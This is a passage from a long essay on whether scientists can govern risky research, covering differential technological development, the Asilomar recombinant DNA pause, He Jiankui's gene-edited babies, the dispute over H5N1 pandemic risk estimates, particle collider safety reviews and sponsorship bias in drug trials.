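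Bostrom replies that every item on Crow and Sarewitz's list depends on prediction. Experience is useful only if the future resembles the past in the right ways, and it takes some foresight to know which institutions will prove resilient. His *Existential Risks* (2002) still recommends disease monitoring, stockpiles of antidotes and quarantine rehearsals, which he thinks would probably be worth the money even if extinction were impossible. But he says that trial and error is futile against existential risks, since nobody would be left to learn from the error. Resilience therefore seems a good answer to most pandemics but a weaker one to a threat designed to defeat the usual defences.

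### Differential technological development

The main reply to the inevitability argument is that people can still affect how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom agreed that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. He therefore proposed differential technological development, the strategy that Cremer and Kemp criticise. In biology, he wanted to speed up vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics, and to delay new weapons.

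The model of competing teams can show why the order of discoveries matters even if all of them are certain. Suppose a dangerous technology arrives at a rate of 0.5 per year and the defence against it at a rate of 0.25. The dangerous technology then has a two-in-three chance of arriving first, and if it does, the defence takes another 4 years on average. The expected time without protection is 2/3 × 4 years, or 2 years and 8 months.

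If half the capacity behind the dangerous technology withdraws, that technology arrives before the defence only half the time, and the expected time without protection falls to 2 years. If the people who withdraw work on the defence instead, and are equally good at it, the dangerous technology arrives first one time in three and the expected wait for the defence is only 2 years. The expected time without protection then falls to 8 months. Both technologies still arrive in every case. Real virologists might not be much good at designing air filters, but even a less efficient switch would shorten the time without protection more than withdrawal alone.

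Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, explain how funders and governments might start from a specific risk and sort technologies by whether they increase or reduce it. A safety technology, such as carbon capture for a coal plant, makes a risky technology less harmful. A defensive technology protects people from the harm, and a substitute, such as wind power, does the same job with less risk. Funders and governments would then need to judge whether they could foresee the effects well enough and whether they could change the timing. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible, and they offer the method as one part of wider governance.

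To reduce the risk of pandemics, a funder might delay experiments that make viruses more transmissible. Meanwhile, it could pay for a safety technology (better laboratory containment), a defence (air filters) and a substitute (harmless stand-in viruses).

### Objections to sorting

Some people doubt that anyone can do much to change the order in which technologies arrive. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) considers the possibility that inventions would appear in a very similar order if history ran again. Sandberg thinks many technologies develop slowly and independently, so their order depends heavily on chance. He suggests that people could have invented vaccines before long sea voyages began, which would have prevented massive epidemics in the Americas. But some sequences are fixed because one technology requires another. Nobody could make a telescope without clear glass, and vaccine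 designers usually have to study the pathogen first. Slowing research on a danger can therefore also slow the defence against it.

Dual-use research is also hard to classify as either dangerous or protective. The mousepox work was both, so either label alone would have been partly wrong. Individual experiments might be easier to classify than whole technologies, but reviewers would still depend on experts with a stake in the decision.

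Bostrom's judgments in 2002 show how much depends on who decides which technologies to speed up or slow down. He thought a development that helped attackers and defenders equally could still be good if it came from "countries we identify as responsible". Governments elsewhere would choose different countries. He also wanted superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to arrive early, because it could help with other risks and because people would have to face its dangers eventually. Many people who worry about human extinction now regard superintelligence as the technology that most needs slowing down.

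Scientists whose field is labelled dangerous have a more personal reason to object, because they could lose grants and students. They may also know the field much better than the people who labelled it. Polanyi would have expected the labels to be wrong often.

Sandberg concentrates on speeding up protective technologies, partly because controls have a mixed record, though he accepts that slowing dangerous technologies can also matter. Speeding up protection requires much less agreement. A foundation can pay for better air filters without settling whether a particular virus experiment is too dangerous, and virologists have little reason to resist. But nobody knows how to build a defence against some dangers, and developing one might take decades even with more funding. In those cases, slowing the dangerous work is the only part of the strategy that could help in time.

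## Can scientists restrain their own work?

Scientists have occasionally slowed dangerous research before any law required it. In the best-known case, which Sundaram calls canonical, molecular biologists agreed in 1974 to put off some of the first experiments in genetic engineering.

### The 1974 pause

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University was working with SV40, a monkey virus that can turn human cells cancerous in the laboratory. Berg's group planned to test whether the virus's genes would be taken up by a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, a species of bacteria that also lives in the human gut. Microbiologists who heard of the plan urged Berg to call it off, and he did so in early 1972 (Peterson, 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*).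 Many people entering the field had trained as biochemists and had never learned the precautions that microbiologists routinely take to avoid infecting themselves.

Berg's decision restrained only his own laboratory. By 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had found a much easier way to put foreign genes into bacteria, and other scientists began asking for the materials. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some of them planned the kind of tumour virus experiment Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," he recalled. As the unilateralist's curse would suggest, one scientist's restraint achieved little while others were willing to go ahead.

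At a conference in June 1973, a participant said that they could now "put together any DNAs we want to". The organisers set aside half an hour the next morning to discuss the hazards, but many people had left by then. Those who remained decided to write to the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to lead a study group.

In July 1974 the group published its answer in *Science* as a letter titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They asked only for caution with a third, much larger group of experiments. They conceded that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated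 risk" and that some worthwhile research might never happen. The pause would last until somebody had evaluated the hazards or found a way to contain them. They also called for an international meeting early the next year.

The 1974 pause had almost no precedent. The closest that Peterson mentions is an April 1940 agreement among physicists outside Germany, Japan and Italy not to publish results that might help those countries build an atomic bomb. Yet, as far as anyone knows, scientists everywhere observed the pause.

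### The Asilomar conference

The promised meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Peterson counts 153 participants: 83 molecular biologists from the United States, 50 from other countries, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers. A few scientists worked for companies such as Merck and General Electric. The organisers mostly invited people they knew or knew of. They did ask Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard microbiologist who belonged to the radical group Science for the People, but when he couldn't come, they turned down the younger colleague he suggested instead. The journalists had to stay for the whole meeting and could not file stories until it ended.

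The scientists argued fiercely. Some feared that calling any experiment hazardous would turn the pause into a permanent ban. Others thought governments would ban the research if scientists seemed complacent. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, heckled the others, saying they couldn't even measure the risks. Berg later recalled that the debate changed when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and setting safety rules to match, so that people no longer had to choose between allowing all the experiments and banning them all.

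The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* set out four levels of containment. At the lowest, workers wore laboratory coats and didn't eat, drink or smoke at the bench. The second level also banned sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth. The third added gloves, weakened bacteria, and air pressure low enough that air only flowed into the room. The fourth, for the most dangerous permitted work, required airlocks, showers and treated exhaust air. The participants agreed that nobody should yet do certain experiments even at that level, including some with highly dangerous pathogens or genes for toxins.

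Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, suggested the weakened bacteria. He wanted to "disarm" the organisms so that they would die outside the laboratory. Later American rules required some experiments to use strains in which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside. If a worker spilled a billion of them, about ten would live. Such strains gave a laboratory some protection even when its staff were careless.

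David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told participants at the start that the meeting would not cover biological warfare or whether anyone should do the research at all. The agenda also left out gene therapy, the alteration of human genes to treat disease. The historian Charles Weiner, whom Sundaram quotes, complained that the scientists had defined the issue as "a technical problem to be solved by technical means". The narrow agenda probably helped them agree within a few days. But the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) reports that members of the friendly Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. Better containment of legitimate experiments could not stop a secret weapons programme.

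### From advice to funding rules

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into guidelines. Many scientists thought its committee's first draft was too lax. Berg criticised it, 48 biologists signed a letter of protest, and the committee tightened the draft in December 1975. Some of the pressure for strictness therefore came from the scientists who would have to obey the rules. The NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, brought in outsiders, including ethicists, a judge and two college students, though some scientists didn't want the public involved.

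NIH issued its guidelines for recombinant DNA research in mid-1976. It could legally regulate only its own staff and the scientists it funded through grants and contracts. It also paid for the research it was restraining and relied on university committees to check compliance. But according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, so a scientist who ignored the guidelines could lose her funding.

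NIH had less power over companies. The government later reached some of them through the Food and Drug Administration, which announced that it would approve products made with recombinant DNA only if their developers had followed the guidelines. Congress considered several bills but passed none, partly because scientists lobbied to keep oversight with NIH. In Britain, by contrast, a regulator could enforce similar rules in industrial, government and university laboratories.

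The hazards proved much smaller than feared, and NIH relaxed the guidelines as the evidence came in. Katja Grace studied the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from AI. In MIRI's summary, *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), she concludes that the specific dangers were "effectively nonexistent", and that experts disagree about whether the scientists should have known this at the time. She finds that the conference improved general laboratory safety and plausibly averted regulation. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can stop when they think their work might be dangerous, but it probably didn't prevent a catastrophe.

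The guidelines remained after the fears that prompted them had faded. In August 2026, NIH released a draft policy on research with biohazards that would replace the guidelines, according to the agency's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*.

### Why the pause held

In 1974 few laboratories could do the experiments, and their leaders mostly knew one another, so a scientist who broke the pause would have had trouble hiding it. The experiments also required specialised enzymes to cut the DNA. One commercial supplier enclosed a notice that it sold its enzymes on the understanding that nobody would use them for the experiments in Berg's letter.

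Funders also backed the pause. In Britain, the Medical Research Council in effect banned the experiments the letter named. The British public was already nervous because smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and killed two people.

It also helped that scientists expected the pause to end. The letter covered only some experiments and included a promise of a meeting within months. Scientists who observed the pause lost time, but they didn't fall behind rivals who were also waiting. By 1976 they were losing patience, and Fredrickson was warned that scientists were "close to mutiny" over the wait for the guidelines. The pause might not have lasted another two years.

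Financial interests could have undermined the agreement. Cobb recounts that a few weeks before the conference, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had secretly sought to patent a key technique. If the participants had known, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich. A few years later, when biotechnology companies were competing with one another, the same agreement would have been much harder to reach.

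Fear of the law also played a part. At Asilomar, the law professor Roger Dworkin explained how courts could hold scientists liable for accidents and how the Department of Labor could regulate their laboratories. Peterson thinks the talk strengthened support for required safety practices. Asilomar was therefore partly a success for outside control, since scientists had a reason to write strict rules for themselves before others imposed them.

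### What researchers say about governance

Scientists may be less willing to take on such a role than Asilomar suggests. For *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, Nathan and Hyams (2022) interviewed fifteen people working on AI or biotechnology in universities, companies and civil society, for 30 to 80 minutes each. They started with their own and colleagues' contacts, asked those people to suggest others, and then sought people to fill gaps in seniority, field, location and gender. More than a third of the interviewees were at the top of their fields. Four fifths worked in the United States and the rest in the European Union.

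Nathan and Hyams grouped their interviewees' comments into four themes. The first, which they call the "engineering mindset", is a strong curiosity about how things work that can crowd out interest in policy. One senior AI researcher found governance "boring and distressing". Another interviewee said computer scientists know someone will have to build institutions to control what they are making, but think "it's somebody else's job".

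The second theme was self-government. A leading biologist said that his field's problem was that "we can't get anyone else to govern us". Several people praised a consortium of companies that make DNA to order, though membership is largely voluntary and the consortium covers only about 80% of orders. One of its founders recalled having to confront people who argued that a company would bear no responsibility if it sold smallpox to a customer who released it. Interviewees doubted that anything like Asilomar would happen today. One thought biologists had wrongly concluded from Asilomar that there was never anything to worry about.

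The third theme was incentives. Interviewees often attributed good and bad conduct to money and careers. Some thought academic incentives worked well because scientists who break the rules lose their funding, but several noted that technical work pays best, which draws talented people away from policy. The last theme was norms and persuasion, including academic fashion and moral argument. A few interviewees credited effective altruism with keeping some researchers interested in governance.

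Many interviewees had detailed ideas about governance, often for a neighboring field, but described their colleagues as indifferent. Collingridge thought a technology was easiest to steer early in its development. Nathan and Hyams worry that the people best placed to steer it then may ignore their influence, while those who care about the danger work on something else.

There are two proposed explanations for the contrast between the interviewees and their supposedly indifferent colleagues. Scientists may care more than they admit to one another, or the study may have attracted unusually concerned people. If scientists hide their concern, a collective statement might bring it out, but if most really are indifferent, it won't.

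Fifteen people chosen in this way can show which attitudes exist and how people justify them, but not how common those attitudes are. Even if the fifteen had been a random sample and ten had called governance somebody else's job, the true share among all such researchers could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. The study also can't compare biologists with AI researchers, or Americans with Chinese scientists, whom it didn't include. And what people say in an interview may differ from what they would do if a colleague told them about a reckless experiment.

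### He Jiankui and the gene-edited babies

In 2017 and 2018, dozens of people faced a similar choice. He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the husband had HIV and used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on their embryos to try to make the children resistant to the virus. A standard fertility procedure already prevented the fathers from passing it on. A woman in the trial gave birth to twin girls in October 2018. The experiment threatened a few children and their descendants rather than humanity, but it tested whether scientists' shared disapproval could stop a colleague.

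Most leading scientists thought it was far too early to make gene-edited humans. At a meeting in California in early 2017, He Jiankui himself called doing so before solving the safety problems "extremely irresponsible behavior". Five weeks later, he applied to a hospital for ethical approval to do it. The profession's written guidance was less clear. A committee of the American national academies had concluded in 2017 that trials "might be permitted" if they met strict criteria, which it admitted were vague. He Jiankui later insisted that he had met them all.

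He hadn't kept his plans very secret. His publicist, Ryan Ferrell, listed about sixty people outside the study who had known or suspected, as Cohen (2019) reports in *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’*. Their reactions varied widely:

- Matthew Porteus, a Stanford doctor who had helped write the 2017 report, spent at least half an hour angrily explaining why the plan was wrong. He then assumed he had talked his visitor out of it, but the trial was already under way.
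- Stephen Quake, He Jiankui's former supervisor at Stanford, discouraged him at first and later told him to get proper ethical approval. When he heard of the pregnancy, he wrote, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!"
- Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate, objected that the experiment risked the child's health, and asked not to be "kept in the loop".
- Steve Lombardi, a business consultant, warned about the ethics but also looked for investors.

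According to an update to Williams's article *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*, the news outlet STAT reported in 2022 that Michael Deem, He Jiankui's doctoral adviser, had regularly received data from the trial. Deem denied this through his lawyers.

Formal review didn't stop the experiment either. The application for ethical approval carried seven signatures, and the committee's chair had once been a director of He Jiankui's company. The hospital later said it suspected forgery and that the committee had never met to discuss the study.

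No one stopped the work before the twins were born. The journalist Antonio Regalado exposed it in November 2018 after finding it in a Chinese clinical trial registry, where He Jiankui had posted it. By then another woman was pregnant with an edited embryo. He Jiankui's university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

Only one person needed to raise the alarm. If each of the sixty had independently had a 5% chance of reporting the trial to the authorities, the chance of at least one report would have been 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. Cohen describes many private objections but no such report. The sixty probably weren't deciding independently, because each could assume that someone closer to the project would act. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment* (2018), some didn't believe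 he would go through with it. Others learned of it only after the pregnancy had begun.

They also disagreed about whether they should have reported him. Baltimore, who co-chaired the 2018 summit on gene editing, said that people who hear of such a plan should tell someone. In Xconomy's interview *JK Told Me He Was Planning This* (2018), Porteus replied that science would lose a lot if researchers couldn't trust one another to keep confidences, though he thought he could have asked a senior colleague for advice without naming anyone. A profession that wants warnings needs to settle this in advance and say who should receive them.

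Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine, partly blames the 2017 committee for not setting a clear enough limit. Alta Charo, one of its members, doubts that a call for a moratorium would have changed He Jiankui's mind. She may well be right about him, but a clear prohibition might have changed what the other sixty did, because it is easier to report a colleague for breaking a definite rule than for misjudging vague criteria.

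### Asilomar fifty years later

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology. The organisers deliberately invited many more young researchers, women and people from poorer countries than had come in 1975, as well as activists and artists. They put biological weapons on the agenda, along with AI and the dangers of mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules.

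This larger group couldn't agree on a single set of rules. Cobb, who attended, says participants drafted nearly 30 statements, which they called "entreaties", and the organisers published the 27 that at least a tenth of attendees endorsed. The meeting largely avoided gain-of-function research, though the organisers had raised it, and didn't debate human genetic engineering.

Before the meeting had produced anything, some critics challenged its democratic legitimacy and opposed letting scientists regulate themselves, in an open statement reported in GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025). But the meeting was far more representative than the one in 1975, and this seems to have made agreement harder. The 1975 scientists had agreed on common rules partly by keeping out people who wanted to discuss other topics.

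Gene editing has also become cheap and widely available. Michigan Public (2025) interviewed one person who found it hard to imagine another Asilomar for this reason and no longer thought researchers alone should decide how science moves forward. The 1974 pause depended on a few dozen laboratories, but a similar one might now need thousands to cooperate.

### When restraint is likely to work

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (2021) found only six historical cases that somewhat resembled AI development. Scientists or companies seemed more likely to restrain themselves when the risk was obvious, the field was small, the government looked ready to step in, and gatekeepers such as journals supported them. Peterson reports that commentators hold a similar view, but add that the research should be new and that nobody should yet have a commercial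 interest in it. AI companies that write their own safety rules already have such an interest.

Recombinant DNA research met nearly all of these conditions in 1974. He Jiankui worked in a large international field with many sources of money, and he hoped to build a business on the technique. But the two cases differ in so many ways that we can't tell from them which condition matters most. We don't know, for example, whether the scientists at Asilomar would have held back without the threat of legislation.

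It is also unclear how long scientists would hold back from research that proved dangerous. The 1974 pause lasted about two years, after which most of the work went ahead. If the early studies had confirmed the hazards, the same scientists would have had to give up some of the most promising research in biology for decades, while anyone who defied the pause could have pursued it without competition.

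## Does it matter who judges the risk?

In 2011 two teams of virologists altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists often use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it seldom passed from one person to another. If the altered viruses spread among people as they did among ferrets, an escape from the lab could start a deadly pandemic.

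Both teams behind the H5N1 experiments were subcontractors on the same NIH grant, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* reports that when the teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, the editors asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review them. The board's 25 voting members came from fields as different as microbiology, law enforcement and publishing, but the board advised NIH, which had funded the experiments.

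In December 2011 the board recommended leaving out the details that would let others repeat the work. The next month Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. In March 2012, after reading revised papers, the board's members voted unanimously to let Kawaoka publish in full and by twelve to six to let Fouchier do so. The scientists extended their pause and ended it themselves a year after announcing it, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

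The board was independent of Fouchier but relied on him to tell it what he had made, and his description of the virus changed between the two decisions. He had first called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". In early 2012 he explained that it spread less readily than seasonal flu, and that ferrets that caught it through the air hadn't died. Michael Imperiale, a member of the board, complained that this "is not what was in the paper". Two critics of the experiments, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby, collected these remarks in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015).

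### Two estimates of the same danger

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported a pause that the American government had just placed on funding for this kind of work. They estimated the risk by multiplying two probabilities. The first was the chance that somebody in the laboratory becomes infected. American laboratories working with especially dangerous agents had reported four infections in high-containment facilities over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. The second was the chance that one infected worker would start an outbreak that spread around the world, which simple models put at between 5% and 60%. So the chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year was

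4/2,044 × (0.05 to 0.6) ≈ 0.0001 to 0.001

or between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Ten laboratories doing such work for ten years would have somewhere between a 1% and a 10% chance of causing a pandemic.

They said this might be too high, for example because the best laboratories take extra precautions or because a virus adapted to ferrets might spread poorly in humans. It might also be too low, since the 2,044 laboratory-years included less dangerous work, and some countries have weaker safety standards than the United States.

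Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, used the same accident records and got a very different answer. None of the recorded infections involved a virus, so he put the rate at less than one in 70,000 worker-years. He multiplied this by 0.1 for his laboratory's airtight cabinets, training and rule that staff handle animals in pairs, by 0.35 for vaccination, and by 0.2 for prompt treatment with antiviral drugs. The chance of infection per worker per year was then below

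1/70,000 × 0.1 × 0.35 × 0.2 ≈ 1 in 10 million

For the chance of onward spread, he started with the same 5% to 60%. He divided it by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would give off less virus, and by 100 again because quarantine would leave the worker in contact with one person at most, instead of about 100. Finally he halved it because the virus was adapted to ferrets:

(0.05 to 0.6) ÷ (100 × 100 × 2) = 0.0000025 to 0.00003

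Even with the higher figure, a laboratory with ten workers would start an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years, which Fouchier compared with the Earth's age of about 5 billion years.

His estimate is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. The gap breaks down as follows:

| Where the estimates differ | Reduces the risk by a factor of | Fouchier's basis |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only infections with viruses | 4 | Accident records |
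| Ten workers instead of the average 34 | 3.4 | His own laboratory |
| Cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccination | 2.9 | Studies of seasonal flu vaccine |
| Antiviral drugs | 5 | Studies of patients |
| Less virus given off | 100 | Assumption informed by studies |
| Quarantine | 100 | Usual number of contacts |
| Virus adapted to ferrets | 2 | Judgement from animal experiments |

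The differences over infection multiply to a factor of about 2,000, and the differences over onward spread multiply to 20,000. Most of the gap comes from the two factors of 100. Without them, the estimates would still differ enormously, by a factor of about 4,000, but neither would put the expected wait for an accident beyond the lifetime of the planet.

### Interest, expertise and method

Fouchier knew his laboratory far better than his critics did, and an average across American facilities is a poor guide to the risk at one with airtight cabinets and vaccinated staff. A regulator deciding whether to license that one laboratory would be right to start from his approach. But a government deciding whether to allow the experiments in general needs an estimate that covers all the laboratories that might do them. Part of the gap between the two sides' estimates therefore exists because they were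 answering different questions.

Differences in method explain more of the disagreement. Lipsitch and Inglesby objected that a record with no infections doesn't show that the infection rate is close to zero. By a standard statistical rule, if something hasn't happened in *n* years of observation, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n* per year. For 2,044 laboratory-years that is 0.15%, not much below the 0.2% they had started with. They also thought that vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker perhaps five to eight times less infectious, rather than 100 times. And many workers in the accident records were already vaccinated against the germs they handled, so Fouchier had counted some of the same protection twice.

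Quarantine helps only if somebody notices the exposure. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that came to light in 2014, staff took dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they wrongly believed it was harmless or uncontaminated. Suppose one infection in ten goes unnoticed. Those infected workers go home as usual and get no antiviral drugs, so quarantine can't reduce the danger more than tenfold. Fouchier multiplies the effects of these safeguards as if each would fail independently, but a single oversight could defeat several at once.

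Fouchier's personal stake in the research may explain why the uncertain figures all came out so low. He declared that the European Union and NIH funded his work on transmission and that he held a patent on a related technique. He also wanted to restart the experiments. Where nobody had measured a safeguard's effect, he chose a large round number and called it conservative. But someone who sincerely trusted his own laboratory might have chosen the same numbers. Lipsitch had no experiment of his own at stake, but he had already argued publicly against this research and may have been reluctant to find it safe.

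The dispute over the ferrets is harder to explain by differences in expertise. If a virus that spreads among ferrets probably won't spread among people, the experiment is less dangerous, but it is also less useful for recognising a coming human pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby consider a case in which only a quarter of such viruses would be dangerous to people. The risk would then be a quarter of their estimate, and they would still consider it exceptionally high. Health officials who relied on the results would pursue the wrong strain three times out of four. Fouchier answered that virologists can still use ferrets to learn how transmission works in general, as immunologists use mice. That is a reasonable defence of basic research, but relying on it means giving up some of the practical benefit that had helped to justify the risk.

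### Safety reviews of particle colliders

Physicists have also judged whether their own experiments might cause a catastrophe. In 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory near New York, newspapers asked whether it could destroy the Earth. The main worry was the strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Brookhaven's director asked four physicists from MIT and Yale to assess the risk, and three theorists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, wrote a separate paper on it.

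Both groups thought the disaster was extremely unlikely on theoretical grounds. They also used evidence from cosmic rays, particles from space that often carry more energy than a collider can produce. If cosmic ray collisions made dangerous strangelets, the strangelets should have destroyed the Moon or made a great many stars explode. Neither has happened, so one can calculate an upper limit on the risk.

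Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found that the reviewers had badly misjudged what their limits meant. The Brookhaven group wrote that even on fairly pessimistic assumptions there was "a comfortable margin of error", when their calculation showed only that the chance of destroying the Earth was below about 1 in 10,000. The CERN theorists' main limit was 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life, from which they concluded that it would be safe to run it for 500 million years. That is 50 million decades, and 50 million times 2 in 100 million is one, so their limit was consistent with a high probability of destroying the planet during that time.

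Kent also multiplied the limit by the world's population of 6 billion, which gives up to 120 expected deaths. He thought it uncontroversial that nobody would approve a physics experiment certain to kill 120 members of the public. He stressed that these figures were upper limits and that the real risk might be zero. After he complained, the Brookhaven reviewers removed their reassurance and said that they wouldn't try to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent believed that the American government had approved the experiments partly on the strength of the original version. Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version in April 2003.

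CERN's much larger machine, the Large Hadron Collider, raised the fear of a microscopic black hole that might swallow the Earth. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson traces how the reassurances changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, theorists showed that CERN's might, if space has extra dimensions. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, a process nobody has observed. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory of Hawking radiation questioned it.

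CERN's management then commissioned another review. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) still expected black holes to evaporate, but added arguments in case that was wrong. They calculated that cosmic rays had already caused collisions on the Earth equivalent to about 100,000 of the collider's research programmes, without harm. This comparison is imperfect, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the planet, while one made in a collider could be slow enough to stay. So they also relied on white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop a fast black hole. If cosmic rays made dangerous black holes, some very old stars that astronomers can see would no longer exist.

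Four of the five reviewers worked in CERN's theory division, and the fifth worked at an institute in Moscow. One of the four, Michelangelo Mangano, had co-written the paper behind the argument about dense stars, so he was partly reviewing his own work. His co-author, Steven Giddings, was due to take up a visiting position at CERN.

Johnson also shows how confidence grew as the conclusion moved up the organisation. Giddings and Mangano had found no risk "of any significance". The reviewers wrote of "no conceivable danger", and CERN's scientific policy committee said the work excluded "any possibility" of danger. No new evidence had appeared between these statements. John Ellis, one of the reviewers, later called such reviews a "foregone conclusion", because the cosmic-ray argument always settles the matter. He may well be right about the physics, but a reviewer who is already sure of the answer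 is less likely to notice a mistake in the reasoning.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Mistakes matter most when the estimated risk is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates a risk really gives the probability of harm *if the argument is sound*. The full probability is

P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

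where the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose that a safety review puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does, the second part of the formula comes to one in a million. The total risk is then about a thousand times what the reviewers calculated, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that they were wrong.

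A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study of medical journals that estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff, who know that lives are at stake, get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. The CERN theorists' paper on strangelets needed about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 3 in 1,000 chance of at least one error.

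The collider argument did have a flaw. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed in 2005 that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, since only survivors can observe it. They repaired the argument and still found a very low risk, but the Brookhaven collider had been running for five years by then.

The formula raises Fouchier's estimate sharply. Suppose there is a 99% chance that his argument is sound and a 1% chance that it is wrong and the true risk is his critics' lowest figure, 1 in 10,000 per laboratory-year. The overall risk is then about one in a million per laboratory-year, more than 30,000 times his figure. A 1% chance that Lipsitch and Inglesby were wrong and the true risk was zero would lower their estimate by only 1%.

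Critics do make mistakes, though. In a paper calling for rigorous calculation, Lipsitch and Inglesby wrote that a pandemic would kill at least 2 million people if it infected 24% of 7 billion people and killed 1% of those infected. Those numbers give about 17 million deaths. The error doesn't affect their estimate of how likely a pandemic is.

The weakest part of the formula is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what that chance is. A mistake in the proof that black holes are harmless wouldn't make black holes likely, and someone who wanted to stop an experiment could always pick a number large enough to justify stopping it. They reply that the method doesn't forbid everything. Dropping a pencil, for example, has no plausible way of ending the world, so dropping it seems no more dangerous than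 not dropping it. But this leaves plenty of room for disagreement about experiments with a speculative route to catastrophe.

A second, independent argument helps. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both fail is one in a million. The 2008 collider review gained a lot from combining several arguments in this way. But a second opinion from the same close-knit group adds much less, because its members' mistakes may not be independent. This is a reason to choose outside reviewers even if everyone in the group is honest.

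### Evidence from drug trials

There are too few reviews of catastrophic risk to measure how much a reviewer's interests matter. Medicine has much more data, because companies pay for many trials of their own drugs and other funders pay for similar ones. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review of medical evidence for Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared the two kinds of trial. Trials sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent trials found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 company trials would.

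The journal version, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2018), reports that company trials did no worse than others on most standard measures of quality and somewhat better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received the treatment. But a sponsor can influence a study in ways that these measures miss. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several that the reviewers had in mind, including how researchers frame the question, which results they report and how they present their conclusions. Lundh and colleagues also found that conclusions matched the results less often in sponsored studies, and the increasingly confident language at CERN looks rather similar.

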